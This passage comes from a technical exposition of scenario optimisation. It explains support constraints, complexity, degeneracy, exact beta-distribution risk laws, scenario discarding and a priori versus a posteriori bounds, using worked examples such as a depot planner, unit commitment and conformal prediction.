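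In a non-convex problem, a scenario can affect the solution by ruling out a better decision far from it. Suppose the planner has only days 1 and 4 on record. The lorry leaves at 8:00, fifty minutes after the day 1 closure ended, so the day 1 constraint is not active. But without day 1 the lorry could leave at 6:00, and without day 4 it could leave at 7:10. Both days therefore belong to the only support list, and the complexity is 2 even though the planner is choosing a single number. A convex problem never has more support constraints than variables. Campi and colleagues show a non-convex program in which removing any one of six constraints changes the solution.

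If the planner then adds days 2 and 3, the problem becomes degenerate, because those two days together also rule out every departure before 7:05. No two closures in the table begin or end at the same time, and moving each by a minute or two would leave both support lists in place. With hundreds of days on record, many different sets of days would usually rule out the early departures. Garatti and Campi conclude that degeneracy is the norm in non-convex problems, and admit that this makes the word a poor choice. Their 2024 upper bounds on the risk hold with or without degeneracy, as long as the user counts all the scenarios in a support list and not just the support scenarios.

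### Faster counting in convex problems

In a convex problem only active constraints can matter, so the user does not have to test all N scenarios. A solver also returns a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much the optimal value would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. Inactive constraints have a multiplier of zero. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) proves that in a non-degenerate convex problem every support scenario has a non-zero multiplier, so a single solve narrows down the candidates. In non-convex problems, its method needs N solves even in the easy cases.

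The Scen-Opt toolbox, which handles linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs, builds on the same idea. It solves the full problem once, keeps the constraints whose multipliers exceed 10^-8, and solves the problem again with only these constraints. If the optimal cost is the same, it runs the greedy algorithm on them. If the cost differs, perhaps because of numerical error, it runs the greedy algorithm on the full list. If the algorithm discards a constraint that is active at the solution, the toolbox reports the problem as degenerate. Comparing costs rather than decisions is safe only because the toolbox assumes that every problem has a unique solution.

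A single pass is enough because a scenario that is necessary when the pass reaches it stays necessary as later ones are removed. Wooding and colleagues instead justify the single pass by claiming that removing constraints cannot turn another constraint into a support constraint. The two days with 870 crates are a counterexample, since removing either one makes the other a support constraint.

Six of the twelve benchmarks show the range of sizes and times on a desktop computer:

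| Benchmark | Variables | Scenarios | Complexity found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest interval containing all points | 2 | 100 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Robot navigation | 118 | 500 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Power dispatch | 120 | 150 | 34 | 2.9 |
| Radiation therapy (degenerate) | 50 | 200 | 5 | 112.3 |
| Smallest enclosing ellipsoid | 15 | 569 | 5 | 235.6 |
| Growth bound (degenerate) | 12 | 3127 | 6 | 1276.8 |

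In the two degenerate problems, the computed complexity may be too high because the greedy algorithm does not always return the shortest list. Wooding and colleagues also warn about a programming error that would make it too low. If a program solves several versions of a problem in parallel and the versions share variables, one solve can overwrite the results of another, and the risk bound may then be too optimistic.

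### Avoiding repeated solves in non-convex problems

When each solve is slow, the greedy algorithm can become impractical. Gallo and colleagues timed it on the unit commitment problem, in which an electricity producer decides which generators to run in each hour of the day to meet demand at the lowest cost. Their version has four generators and 480 variables, 384 of them binary. A scenario is the hourly demand in mainland Spain on one weekday. They solved the problem twelve times, each with about 360 recorded days. On a laptop, finding the complexity with the greedy algorithm took 4 hours and 33 minutes on average.

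Their alternative, which took half a millisecond, uses the fact that the uncertain element enters the constraints only as an added term. In unit commitment, total output in each hour must be at least that hour's demand, so the only day that matters for a given hour is the one with the highest demand in that hour. The days with the highest demand in at least one of the 24 hours therefore determine which schedules are feasible. The number of these days is at least the complexity and at most 24, and the producer can count them without solving the problem.

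The resulting bound is on the probability that demand on a new day exceeds the recorded maximum in at least one hour. Any schedule that meets the recorded demands can fail only on such a day, so the bound also covers schedules that are not optimal. It can be loose when operating limits force the generators to produce more than the recorded maximum in some hours, because the schedule may still meet a new maximum there. In the twelve runs, the quick count was never below the greedy count, and the difference was small.

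Because counting takes little computation, the producer can collect days in batches and recount after each one, stopping when the count is low enough for the desired bound. The producer must fix the required counts and batch sizes beforehand. For a risk of at most 10% with β = 10^-6, a producer who chooses the number of days in advance needs 533. In 100 trials of the step-by-step method, Gallo and colleagues never needed more than 376 days.

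Many non-convex solvers repeat a simpler step until the answer settles. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) counts every scenario that is a support scenario of at least one step. This can overestimate how many scenarios the final answer depends on, because a scenario can change an intermediate step without changing it, but the method avoids solving the whole problem again for every scenario.

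### Learning the complexity from repeated designs

Someone who solves nearly the same problem many times can learn from the earlier solutions. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, consider a user who does this and wants to choose the number of scenarios N at each step. They assume that the risk v of a decision based on N scenarios has a probability density proportional to

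v^(θ−1) (1 − v)^(N−θ).

This is exactly right when the problem is non-degenerate and always has the same complexity, which θ then equals. After each step the user measures the risk of the latest decision, finds the θ that best fits all the measurements so far, and chooses the smallest N that should meet the target. Berger and Jungers prove that, for problems of fixed complexity, θ converges to the complexity and N ends up within one of its best value.

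The target in the experiments was a risk of at most 10% on at least 90% of the steps. For a problem with complexity 1, like the depot's, meeting this target takes 22 scenarios, since 0.9^22 is just under 0.1. Over 1000 steps, the estimates of θ settled at the true complexity in two problems, one with complexity 1 and the other with complexity 20. The method also met the target over 100 steps of a non-convex path-planning problem with 200 variables, and again when the distribution of the obstacles changed slowly over time. It missed the target on a problem with 400 variables whose complexity varied widely between samples.

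Measuring the risk at every step requires either knowing P or drawing fresh scenarios. In two of their experiments, Berger and Jungers used 10,000 fresh scenarios at each step to estimate the risk to within 2.5 percentage points. The method therefore suits problems in which scenarios take little computation to generate and each solve takes a lot, such as repeatedly planning a robot's path with a simulator. It would not help the depot planner, who has a thousand recorded days and builds only once.

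## Guarantees fixed before the data are seen

Anyone planning data collection has to choose the number of scenarios N before they have a decision whose complexity they can count. In a convex problem they can still bound the risk in advance, because the number of decision variables limits the complexity whatever the data are.

Campi and Garatti proved the bound in 2008 for problems in which a decision consists of d real numbers, the cost is linear, and the decisions appropriate for each scenario form a closed convex set. The risk then satisfies

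P^N{V(z_N) > ε} ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^{N−i},

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The right-hand side is the chance that an event of probability ε happens fewer than d times in N independent trials. For the depot d is 1, and the sum is the planner's (1 − ε)^N. The disease-severity band has three variables (its slope, height and width), and with 100 patients and ε = 11% the three terms add up to the 0.00077 given earlier.

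### Why d variables have at most d support constraints

Let z be the solution and let H be the set of all points that cost less than z. H is convex because the cost is linear. No point of H satisfies every constraint, because z is the cheapest decision that does. By Helly's theorem, if finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common.

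Applied to H and the constraint sets, this result gives a small group of sets with no common point. The group must include H, because all the constraint sets contain z. The rest of the group consists of at most d constraints, which together exclude every point of H and so every point with a lower objective value than z. If the user removes any other scenario, z stays feasible and no point with a lower objective value becomes available. As long as the solution is unique, the decision doesn't change, so the removed scenario was not a support constraint. In the plane, for example, the solution of a convex problem typically lies at a corner where two boundaries meet.

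When some variables must be whole numbers, a version of Helly's theorem still applies, but the limit on support constraints doubles with each such variable. The control example had eight whole-number inputs and one continuous variable, so if its constraints are otherwise convex, the limit is 511 instead of 9. With 1000 scenarios, this guarantees only that the average risk is at most 51%. Campi and colleagues remark that such limits are very large for mixed-integer problems, and that non-convex problems in general have no such limit.

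### The exact law

Campi and Garatti call a problem fully supported if, with probability one, it has exactly d support constraints for every list of at least d scenarios. The bound holds with equality for such problems, which include the depot and the band. Calafiore (2026) gives a short proof of this in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*. In the terms used here, the proof applies to any consistent decision map that always has exactly one support list, of fixed length d.

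Imagine that M fresh scenarios arrive after the decision. We can calculate the probability that all of them confirm it in two ways.

Given the N observed scenarios, each fresh one confirms the decision with probability 1 − V(z_N). The fresh scenarios are independent, so all M confirm it with probability (1 − V(z_N))^M. Averaging over all possible records gives E[(1 − V(z_N))^M].

Now put the N + M scenarios in a single list. The fresh scenarios all confirm z_N exactly when the support list of the long list lies within the first N places:

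- Suppose they all confirm z_N. Then the long list gives the same decision as the first N scenarios. The support list of those N scenarios reproduces that decision, and since there is only one support list, it is also the support list of the long list.
- Suppose instead that the support list lies within the first N places. Every list between the support list and the long list gives the same decision, so the first N scenarios do too. By responsiveness, no fresh scenario can contradict it.

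Since the scenarios are i.i.d., the first N are no different from N scenarios picked at random out of the N + M. Of the C(N + M, N) possible picks, C(N + M − d, N − d) contain all d members of the support list. Dividing the second number by the first and simplifying gives

E[(1 − V(z_N))^M] = C(N, d) / C(N + M, d), for M = 0, 1, 2, ...

With M = 1 the right-hand side is 1 − d/(N + 1), so the average risk is d/(N + 1). For a band with d = 3 fitted to 100 patients, this is 3/101, or about 3%.

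The equation gives the average of every power of 1 − V(z_N), which are its moments. The moments of a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 determine it uniquely, and these match when V(z_N) has the Beta(d, N − d + 1) distribution, whose density is proportional to v^(d−1) (1 − v)^(N−d). The d-th smallest of N numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 has the same distribution. That number exceeds ε exactly when fewer than d of the N numbers are at or below ε, and the probability of this is the binomial sum in Campi and Garatti's bound.

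The proof uses the i.i.d. assumption twice. The power (1 − V(z_N))^M requires the fresh scenarios to be drawn from the same distribution P, independently of the record and of one another. The random pick requires only that every ordering of the N + M scenarios is equally likely, a weaker condition called exchangeability. Under exchangeability alone, the next scenario still contradicts the decision with probability d/(N + 1).

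### When there are fewer than d support constraints

Many problems never have more than d support constraints but often have fewer. For these, Calafiore pads the support list to d scenarios. He gives every scenario a random label between 0 and 1, independent of the data. If the list is two short of d, he adds the two remaining scenarios with the highest labels. A new scenario then passes only if the decision satisfies its constraint and the scenario's label is no higher than the lower of those two. The padded rule always depends on exactly d scenarios, so the exact law applies to it. The rule rejects every scenario whose constraint the original decision violates, and some others, so the original decision's risk is no higher than the rule's.

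Padding still requires a unique support list. In their 2008 proof, Campi and Garatti also cover degenerate convex problems. They shift each constraint by a tiny random amount, which breaks up coincidences such as three boundaries meeting at one point, and then let the shifts shrink to zero. This last step requires the feasible decisions to fill some volume, so the feasible set cannot be only a line or a flat sheet.

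Suppose a firm runs two depots with separate capacities, and the same customers drive demand at both, so that both have their busiest day together. There are two variables, but a single day determines both capacities, so the average risk is 1/(N + 1), half the value the law gives for d = 2. Campi and Garatti compare the narrowest strip and the smallest disc that contain 1650 random points in the plane. Both shapes have three variables, and for both the bound guarantees with confidence 1 − 10^-5 that the shape contains at least 99% of the distribution. This confidence is exact for the strip but conservative for the disc, because two points can determine the disc as the ends of a diameter.

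With many variables, the bound can be far above the actual risk. For the smallest sphere enclosing 1000 points, a problem with 101 variables, the bound at β = 10^-6 is about 15%. The average risk in simulations was only about 3%, because only a few dozen points determined the sphere. Garatti and Campi simulated two other problems that were not fully supported, each with 400 variables and 1000 scenarios. The risk followed a different distribution in each, and neither was the beta distribution. No formula that depends only on d and N can be tight for both problems, which is the reason for bounds that use the complexity observed in the data.

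### How many scenarios to collect

To choose N, the user fixes ε and β and finds the smallest N for which the binomial sum is at most β. A computer does this instantly, but people also like a formula. A common one is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For a risk of 5%, β = 10^-6 and ten variables it gives 953 scenarios, while the binomial sum itself requires only 643.

Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, derive sharper rules. They pick a number a greater than 1 and multiply each term of the sum by a^(d−1−i), which is at least 1 because i never exceeds d − 1. Then they extend the sum to all i up to N. Both steps can only increase it, and the extended sum has a simple closed form:

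a^(d−1) (1 − ε + ε/a)^N.

This is at most β whenever

N ≥ (1/ε) · a/(a − 1) · (ln(1/β) + (d − 1) ln a).

Each choice of *a* gives a valid rule. The table shows several rules applied to the same problem (ε = 5%, β = 10^-6, d = 10).

| Rule | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| Bound from before 2008: C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d) ≤ β | 1396 |
| (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) | 953 |
| Alamo and colleagues, a = 2 | 803 |
| Alamo and colleagues, (1/ε)(d − 1 + ln(1/β) + √(2(d − 1) ln(1/β))) | 772 |
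| Alamo and colleagues, a = 2.718... | 722 |
| Alamo and colleagues, a tuned to d and β | 703 |
| Binomial sum solved by computer | 643 |

The old bound, in the first row, applies the argument that gave 1000(1 − ε)^999 for the depot to all C(N, d) groups of d scenarios. The resulting total can exceed 1, in which case it gives no information about a probability. For the strip around 1650 points, it is 48.4. The old bound does worse as ε shrinks. At β = 10^-5 with ten variables, a risk of 1% requires 2942 scenarios by the 2008 result and 8675 by the old bound.

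The next table solves the binomial sum for a risk of 5%.

| Variables | β = 10^-3 | β = 10^-6 | β = 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 270 | 405 |
| 10 | 447 | 643 | 819 |
| 100 | 2658 | 3071 | 3405 |

With 100 variables, making β a million times smaller takes only 28% more data, because the amount needed depends on β through its logarithm. Going from 10 to 100 variables at β = 10^-6 takes almost five times as much data. The average risk of a fully supported problem is d/(N + 1), so 100 variables need 1999 scenarios to bring the average down to 5%, and about a thousand more to reach confidence 1 − β. Users can therefore choose a β small enough to ignore, but they do have to consider how many variables they tune.

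### The lyrebird tail

If the support list is unique, any number that the complexity never exceeds can replace d in the bound. Otherwise the replacement can fail, as a counterexample named after the tail of a lyrebird shows.

Each scenario δ is a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The decision is a point in the plane, and it is appropriate for δ only if it lies on the curve for δ, which starts at the origin and runs down to a depth of 1. The curve first goes right if δ is positive and left if δ is negative, then bends back across the middle, so the curves together look like a spread of tail feathers. The user wants the lowest point that lies on all the observed curves. Two curves whose δ have the same sign meet only at the origin, while two whose δ have opposite signs also meet once lower down.

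With three or more scenarios, at least two share a sign, so the solution is the origin, and any two scenarios of the same sign reproduce it. The complexity is therefore 2, and it is never higher with fewer scenarios. When N = 2, the two signs differ with probability one half, and the solution is then the lower crossing. A third curve passes through that point with probability zero, so the risk is 100%. If the signs match, the solution is the origin, which lies on every curve, so the risk is zero. The risk therefore exceeds 90% with probability one half, whereas the binomial sum with d = 2 and N = 2 is 1 − ε², or 19% at ε = 90%.

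The proof fails at the step about the random pick. With several support lists, the fresh scenarios all confirm the decision if the first N places contain any one of the lists, so C(N, d)/C(N + M, d) is only a lower bound on the probability. The average risk is still at most d/(N + 1), and here it is 1/2, below the bound of 2/3. But a low average does not stop high risks from occurring too often. The example is only a mild practical warning, because the risk is zero with three or more scenarios.

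The same thing can happen in a convex problem. A three-dimensional variant replaces the curves with flat triangles that share one corner. Its complexity never exceeds 2, and for N = 2 the risk has the same distribution as before. This does not contradict the 2008 theorem, because d would be 3 there, and the theorem also requires feasible sets with volume, which the intersections of the triangles lack. Two questions about degenerate convex problems were still open in 2024. The first is whether the bound with d equal to the number of variables holds when the feasible set has no volume. The second is whether a smaller limit on the complexity can replace the number of variables when the feasible set does have volume. Calafiore's theorem does not settle either question, because its conditions exclude problems with several support lists.

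Calafiore gives a different example of the bound failing. A rule takes N random points on a circle and rejects the longest arc that contains none of them. With 100 points, that arc covers 5.2% of the circle on average, whereas the law would give 2.0% if the arc's two end points were the only support scenarios. The law fails here because those two points do not reproduce the decision. Given only them, the rule would reject the other, longer arc between them. A support list also needs enough points elsewhere to keep the remaining gaps shorter than the rejected arc. Calafiore instead says that a newly accepted point can split the longest arc, which cannot be right, since accepted points lie outside it.

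### Discarding some of the scenarios

A single freak scenario can make a robust decision very expensive, so users may want to drop a few. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, allow any rule for choosing k scenarios to drop, including one that looks at the data and tries out the alternatives. The final solution must violate all k dropped constraints. In a convex problem the probability that the risk exceeds ε is then at most

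C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^{N−i}.

The sum is the earlier one with k + d in place of d, as if each dropped scenario were one more variable. The factor in front accounts for the freedom to choose which scenarios to drop. Suppose the user drops k of the N measurements and takes the shortest interval that contains the rest. They can drop some from the top and the others from the bottom, which gives k + 1 possible intervals. Here d = 2, and the factor is also k + 1. For the depot, d = 1, the only sensible choice is to drop the k busiest days, and the factor is 1.

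Campi and Garatti solved a problem with five variables to fit a cubic curve, with a band of constant width, to 2000 random points. They then removed points greedily, one at a time, and set β = 10^-10 for each of the ten bands they considered.

| Points dropped | Width of the band | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 30 | 3.46 | 5.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
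| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

Dropping ten of the 2000 points makes the band 29% narrower. The user can look at the whole table before choosing a row, because the probability that any of the ten bounds is wrong is at most 10^-9.

*On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2022) removes the factor by no longer letting the user choose which constraints to drop. Its scheme solves the problem, drops all d support constraints at once, solves it again, and so on. For the interval, this means dropping the largest and smallest measurements together at each stage. The probability of exceeding ε is then at most the sum alone, and for some problems, including the interval, it equals the sum. In the five-variable example with 90 points dropped, the factor is about three million, but removing it would lower the bound only from 9.7%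 to 8.4%, again because the bound depends so weakly on β.

In return, users of the scheme must drop scenarios in batches of d, and each stage must be non-degenerate. If a stage has fewer than d support constraints, the scheme fills the batch with other scenarios in an order fixed beforehand, and dropping those might not lower the cost. Unlike Campi and Garatti, Romao and colleagues do not require the final solution to violate every dropped constraint. They later extended the scheme to any number of dropped scenarios, although Calafiore notes that the bound can be loose when that number is not a multiple of d.

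### The same law in conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a method for putting error margins around the output of any predictive model. The user fits the model on one part of the data, then records the size of each prediction's miss on N further cases. The user discards the r largest misses and takes the next largest as the margin for all future predictions. This is the depot problem with r busy days dropped, and the risk is the probability that a true value falls outside its margin. If the size of a miss has a continuous distribution, the risk has a Beta(r + 1, N − r) distribution by Calafiore's theorem.

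The usual guarantee in conformal prediction is an average over samples. The next true value falls outside its margin with probability (r + 1)/(N + 1), which is the M = 1 case of the proof above and needs only exchangeability. With 1000 cases and r = 49, this probability is 5.0%. The beta law also bounds the risk for a single sample of 1000 cases, at 8.9% for β = 10^-6. When several numbers describe each miss, the law is generally no longer exact, because the number of cases that determine the margin can vary from sample to sample.

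## Guarantees read off after the decision is made

For the smallest sphere around 1000 points in 100 dimensions, the a priori bound on the risk is about 15% at β = 10^-6. If the user computes the sphere and finds that it is determined by 28 points, the bound drops to 6.7%. The smallest and largest counts in the simulations, 20 and 43, give bounds of 5.5% and 8.8%.

To work in this order, the user fixes a bound ε(k) for every possible complexity k from 0 to N before looking at the data. The user then makes the decision, finds its complexity and looks up the bound. The guarantee has the form

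P^N{V(z_N) > ε(s*_N)} ≤ β.

The bound, like the risk, now varies from sample to sample. Over all samples, the probability that the risk exceeds the bound is at most β, but this limit is not guaranteed for samples with a particular complexity.

Putting the observed complexity in place of d in the binomial sum can give a guarantee that fails often. Suppose the depot's site already has room for 1000 crates, the planner extends it only if a recorded day needed more, and one day in 1000 does. With probability 0.999^1000, or 37%, a record of 1000 days contains no such day, and the complexity is 0. If the complexity were always 0, no scenario could ever change the decision and the risk would be zero. A planner who treated the observed 0 as if it were certain beforehand would therefore claim zero risk, and would be wrong 37% of the time.

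If the guarantee is computed only after the decision is made, the user can't work out in advance how many scenarios will bring the risk below a target. That requires an a priori bound. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* provides one for decisions with several requirements. This bound can also show whether a design is worth starting, given the data people can collect.

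### The 2018 bound

Campi and colleagues proved an a posteriori bound under only their 2018 assumption that the decision is appropriate for every observed scenario. The bound requires neither convexity nor non-degeneracy.

Suppose a procedure such as the greedy algorithm picks k of the N scenarios that reproduce the decision. Consider the case where it picks the first k, and let z be the decision that these k scenarios give on their own. The other N − k scenarios played no part in making z, so they are fresh tests of it. Since z is also the decision from the full list, the assumption implies that it passed all these tests. If the risk of z is above ε(k), it passes each test with probability below 1 − ε(k), and all of them with probability at most

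(1 − ε(k))^(N−k).

The same limit applies to any other choice of k positions, and there are C(N, k) choices. When k = N no tests are left, so the user sets ε(N) = 1, which no risk can exceed. Adding up the other cases gives

P^N{V(z_N) > ε(s*_N)} ≤ Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} C(N, k) (1 − ε(k))^(N−k).

Any values of ε(k) that make this sum equal to β are valid. The simplest choice gives each of the N terms the same share, β/N:

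ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N · C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)).

With N = 1000 and β = 10^-6, each term equals β/N = 10^-9. There are about 1.4 × 10^15 ways to pick six scenarios out of 1000, so (1 − ε)^994 has to be about 7 × 10^-25, which gives ε(6) = 5.4%. For a complexity of 11, the bound is 7.7%.

Campi and colleagues applied this to the control example with whole-number inputs, where the limit of 511 on the complexity made the a priori bound useless. In their sample of 1000 systems the greedy algorithm found a complexity of 3, so the probability that a new system ends outside the square is at most 3.9%. They repeated the design on 100 new samples. The complexity was always between 3 and 7, the bound was between 3.9% and 5.9%, and it held every time. The complexity also grew very little with the amount of data:

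| Complexity | N = 250 | N = 500 | N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| 4 | 32% | 35% | 26% |
| 5 | 38% | 40% | 35% |
| 6 | 10% | 13% | 26% |
| 7 | 4% | 3% | 8% |

### A tighter bound for consistent maps

For maps that meet the three consistency conditions, a much smaller ε(k) is enough. Campi and Garatti introduced it for non-degenerate problems. Garatti and Campi developed the theory for general decision maps in 2019, still under non-degeneracy, and in 2024 they proved that the upper bound holds without it. Wooding and colleagues state the result in the following form. For k < N, ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

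(β/N) Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} C(m, k) t^(m−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k),

and ε(N) = 1.

The equation is easier to read after multiplying both sides by N ε^(k+1). It then becomes

β · Pr{more than k} = Nε · Pr{exactly k},

where the probabilities refer to how often an event of probability ε happens in N independent trials. A spreadsheet can solve this by trying values of ε. For N = 1000 and β = 10^-6 the solutions are as follows.

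| Complexity | 2018 bound | 2024 bound | Bound if the complexity were always this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 5.4% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 11 | 7.7% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 50 | 20.4% | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 16.1% | 15.1% |

The last column assumes a single support list and comes from the binomial sum. The depot planner knows before collecting any data that the complexity will be 1, so they can claim 1.4%. Someone who learns that the complexity is 1 only by counting has to report 2.0%, because ε(k) must also cover the other complexities that could have occurred.

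If the bound is too high, the user can collect more data and try again, but each attempt adds another chance of error. A user who plans to check the bound after 1000, 2000 and 4000 scenarios can use β/3 each time, which keeps the total chance of error at most β. At a complexity of 6 with 1000 scenarios, this raises the bound from 3.1% to 3.2%.

### How consistency helps

The 2018 proof compares the full list of N scenarios with the k that reproduce the decision. A consistent map also allows comparisons with lists of every length in between, because every list between a support list and the full list gives the same decision.

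Let p_m(k, v) be the probability that m scenarios give a decision with complexity k and risk v, where v stands for a small interval if the risk is continuous. If there are several shortest support lists, we choose one using random labels attached to the scenarios. Since the scenarios are i.i.d., the chosen list is equally likely to occupy any k of the m positions. The probability that the decision has complexity k and risk v and that the list occupies the first k positions is therefore p_m(k, v)/C(m, k).

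Now suppose the first k scenarios are the chosen list for all N. Two things follow for any m from k to N − 1:

- They are also the chosen list for the first m scenarios. If the first m contained a shorter list or one with better labels, it would reproduce the final decision too, and would have been the choice for all N.
- The remaining N − m scenarios all confirm the decision, which for a decision of risk v has probability (1 − v)^(N−m).

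Therefore

p_N(k, v)/C(N, k) ≤ (1 − v)^(N−m) · p_m(k, v)/C(m, k).

This means that a risky decision must be far more common after m scenarios than after N, because most risky decisions fail the extra tests. Since the probability p_m(k, v) cannot exceed 1, p_N(k, v) must be very small.

For k = 1 and v = 2%, comparing N = 1000 with m = 1, as the 2018 proof does, gives a limit of 1000 × 0.98^999, or about 1.7 in a million. With m = 50 the limit is 20 × 0.98^950, or about 0.09 in a million, almost twenty times smaller.

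No single m is best for every k and v, so the last step averages over m = 0, ..., N − 1. With t = 1 − v, the inequalities give

average of p_m(k, v) ≥ p_N(k, v) · [(1/N) Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} C(m, k) t^(m−k)] / [C(N, k) t^(N−k)].

By the equation that defines ε(k), the fraction on the right equals 1/β when v = ε(k), and it grows as v increases. So p_N(k, v) is at most β times the average of p_m(k, v) for every v above ε(k). When we add up this inequality over all k and all v above ε(k), the left side becomes the probability that the risk exceeds its bound. The right side is at most β, because the probabilities for each m add up to at most 1.

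A more general proof, published in 2024, treats these inequalities as the constraints of an optimisation problem and uses duality to bound the worst case for any choice of ε(k). Giving every m the same weight produces the ε(k) above.

The 2018 assumption alone does not justify the intermediate comparisons. For example, when a company places as few service stations as possible at customers' homes, planning for the middle customer alone can give the same plan as planning for all three customers, while planning for the middle customer and one neighbour may give a different plan.

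### A lower bound on the risk

If the problem is also non-degenerate, the risk cannot be much lower than the complexity suggests. Garatti and Campi's 2019 theorem gives both limits through one equation:

C(N, k) t^(N−k) = (β/2N) Σ_{i=k}^{N−1} C(i, k) t^(i−k) + (β/6N) Σ_{i=N+1}^{4N} C(i, k) t^(i−k).

For k < N, the equation has two solutions. The upper bound on the risk is one minus the smaller solution. The lower bound is one minus the larger solution, or zero if the larger solution is above 1. With probability at least 1 − β, the risk lies between these bounds.

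The first sum covers shorter lists, as before, and uses half of β. The second covers lists of more than N and up to 4N scenarios. When there is only one support list and a new scenario confirms the decision, the same support list remains the only one. The inequality between list lengths therefore becomes an equality, which also holds for lists longer than N. For example, a complexity of 50 together with a risk of only 1% would be more than 10^17 times as likely with 4000 scenarios as with 1000, because many more groups of 50 could form the support list. Since no probability can exceed 1, this combination must have a probability below 10^-17 with 1000 scenarios.

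For N = 1000 and β = 10^-6, the bounds on the risk are 2.0% and 9.9% at a complexity of 50, and 5.4% and 16.3% at a complexity of 100. The lower bound is zero until the complexity reaches 13. With 10,000 scenarios and a complexity of 1000, the interval narrows to 8.3% to 11.9%, and the two bounds converge as N grows. The lower bound is useful when a decision has become too cautious, because a risk far below what the user can tolerate may mean that the decision has a worse objective value than necessary.

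Without non-degeneracy, the lower bound can be false. Suppose an ecosystem has 50 equally common species and biologists catch 1000 insects. They will almost certainly find every species, and the shortest support list then has one insect of each, so the complexity is 50. The formula would give a risk of at least 2.0%, but the true risk, averaged over catches, is 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion. The catch has many specimens of each species, so there are an enormous number of possible support lists. When another insect arrives, the chosen support list may change even though the species list doesn't, and the equality between list lengths becomes an inequality again. That inequality is enough for the upper bound of 9.8%, which is still valid but very loose.

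Users can check their own sample for degeneracy, but the non-degeneracy condition concerns all samples of any size. Wooding and colleagues therefore leave the user to judge whether the lower bound applies, even when their toolbox finds no degeneracy.

### Simulations

The experiments that accompanied the 2024 theorem used the problem whose complexity was between 1 and 9 in 500 runs. The decision was a point in the plane with its horizontal coordinate between 0 and 1. Each scenario added a tent-shaped obstacle with sides sloping down at 45 degrees, and the aim was to find the lowest point on or above all the tents. The horizontal position of a tent's peak was uniform, and its height was exponential with mean 0.1. The feasible region has many valleys, so the problem is not convex, but the risk of any point is easy to calculate exactly.

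In every run, with 400 scenarios and β = 10^-4, the risk was below ε(k), where k is the complexity of that run. As the complexity increases from 1 to 9, the newer bound rises from 3.6% to 7.4% and the 2018 bound from 5.2% to 13.4%.

In a much larger experiment in 2019, Garatti and Campi drew 1000 points in 400 dimensions and looked for the smallest level in each coordinate that no point exceeds. This is like building 400 depots at once, with each point giving one day's demands. The complexity is the number of points that are largest in at least one coordinate. With 400 variables, the a priori bound is about 45% at β = 10^-3, whatever the distribution.

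In both distributions used, each coordinate of a point was an independent normal variable plus a number shared by all of that point's coordinates. In the first distribution, the shared number was uniform between 0 and 5. In the second, it was zero for 99% of points and came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2 for the other 1%. A point with a large shared number is high in all 400 coordinates and can be the largest in many of them, so fewer than 400 points usually determine the decision.

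The problem was solved 100,000 times for each distribution, and risk was plotted against complexity. The two clouds of points differed considerably in shape and position, but both were concentrated inside the region given by the two-sided theorem, so complexity accounts for most of the difference between the two problems. The second distribution was also tested with 2000 and 4000 scenarios. At any given complexity, the risk fell and varied less as the number of scenarios grew.

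### How little remains to gain

Berger and Jungers object that finding the complexity can take time exponential in N and that the resulting bound is still conservative. The bound is often conservative for a particular problem, as with the 50 species, but a bound that must hold for every distribution and every consistent map cannot be much lower than the 2024 one. Garatti and Campi argue that for each k some convex problem always has exactly k support constraints, and its risk follows the exact beta law. A valid ε(k) must cover that problem too, so it can't be smaller than the values in the last column of the earlier table. At a complexity of 11, no future theorem could lower such a bound from 4.0% to less than 3.4%.

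Users can't get around this limit by moving β between complexities. Even if they accepted bounds of 100% at every complexity except k, the same convex problem would still impose the same limit at k. For the 2018 bound, Campi and colleagues calculate that giving all of β to k = 10, with N = 1000, lowers the bound from 7.26% to 6.61%. Using consistency reduces the bound much more, and the 2024 bound at that complexity is 3.8%.

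A user who knows more about the problem may get a less conservative guarantee. Berger and Jungers's method, which learns from repeated designs, avoids most of the conservatism. Calafiore shows that the exact distribution of the risk for a given complexity depends on how the probability of that complexity changes with the number of scenarios, which a user can't learn from one data set.

The gap between the a priori and a posteriori bounds is usually larger than any improvement from a sharper formula. For each of the twelve solutions to the unit commitment problem, Gallo and colleagues calculated the a priori bound and the bounds from their quick count and the greedy algorithm. All three bounds were above the measured risk, and the a priori bound was the loosest.

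### Why not hold out a test set?

The alternative of testing on held-out data gave the depot planner a bound of 2.7%, from 500 test days without a failure. More generally, if T test scenarios produce f failures, the risk is below ε with confidence 1 − β, where ε solves

Σ_{i=0}^{f} C(T, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(T−i) = β.

With 500 test scenarios and β = 10^-6, one failure raises the bound to 3.3%, and six raise it to 5.3%.

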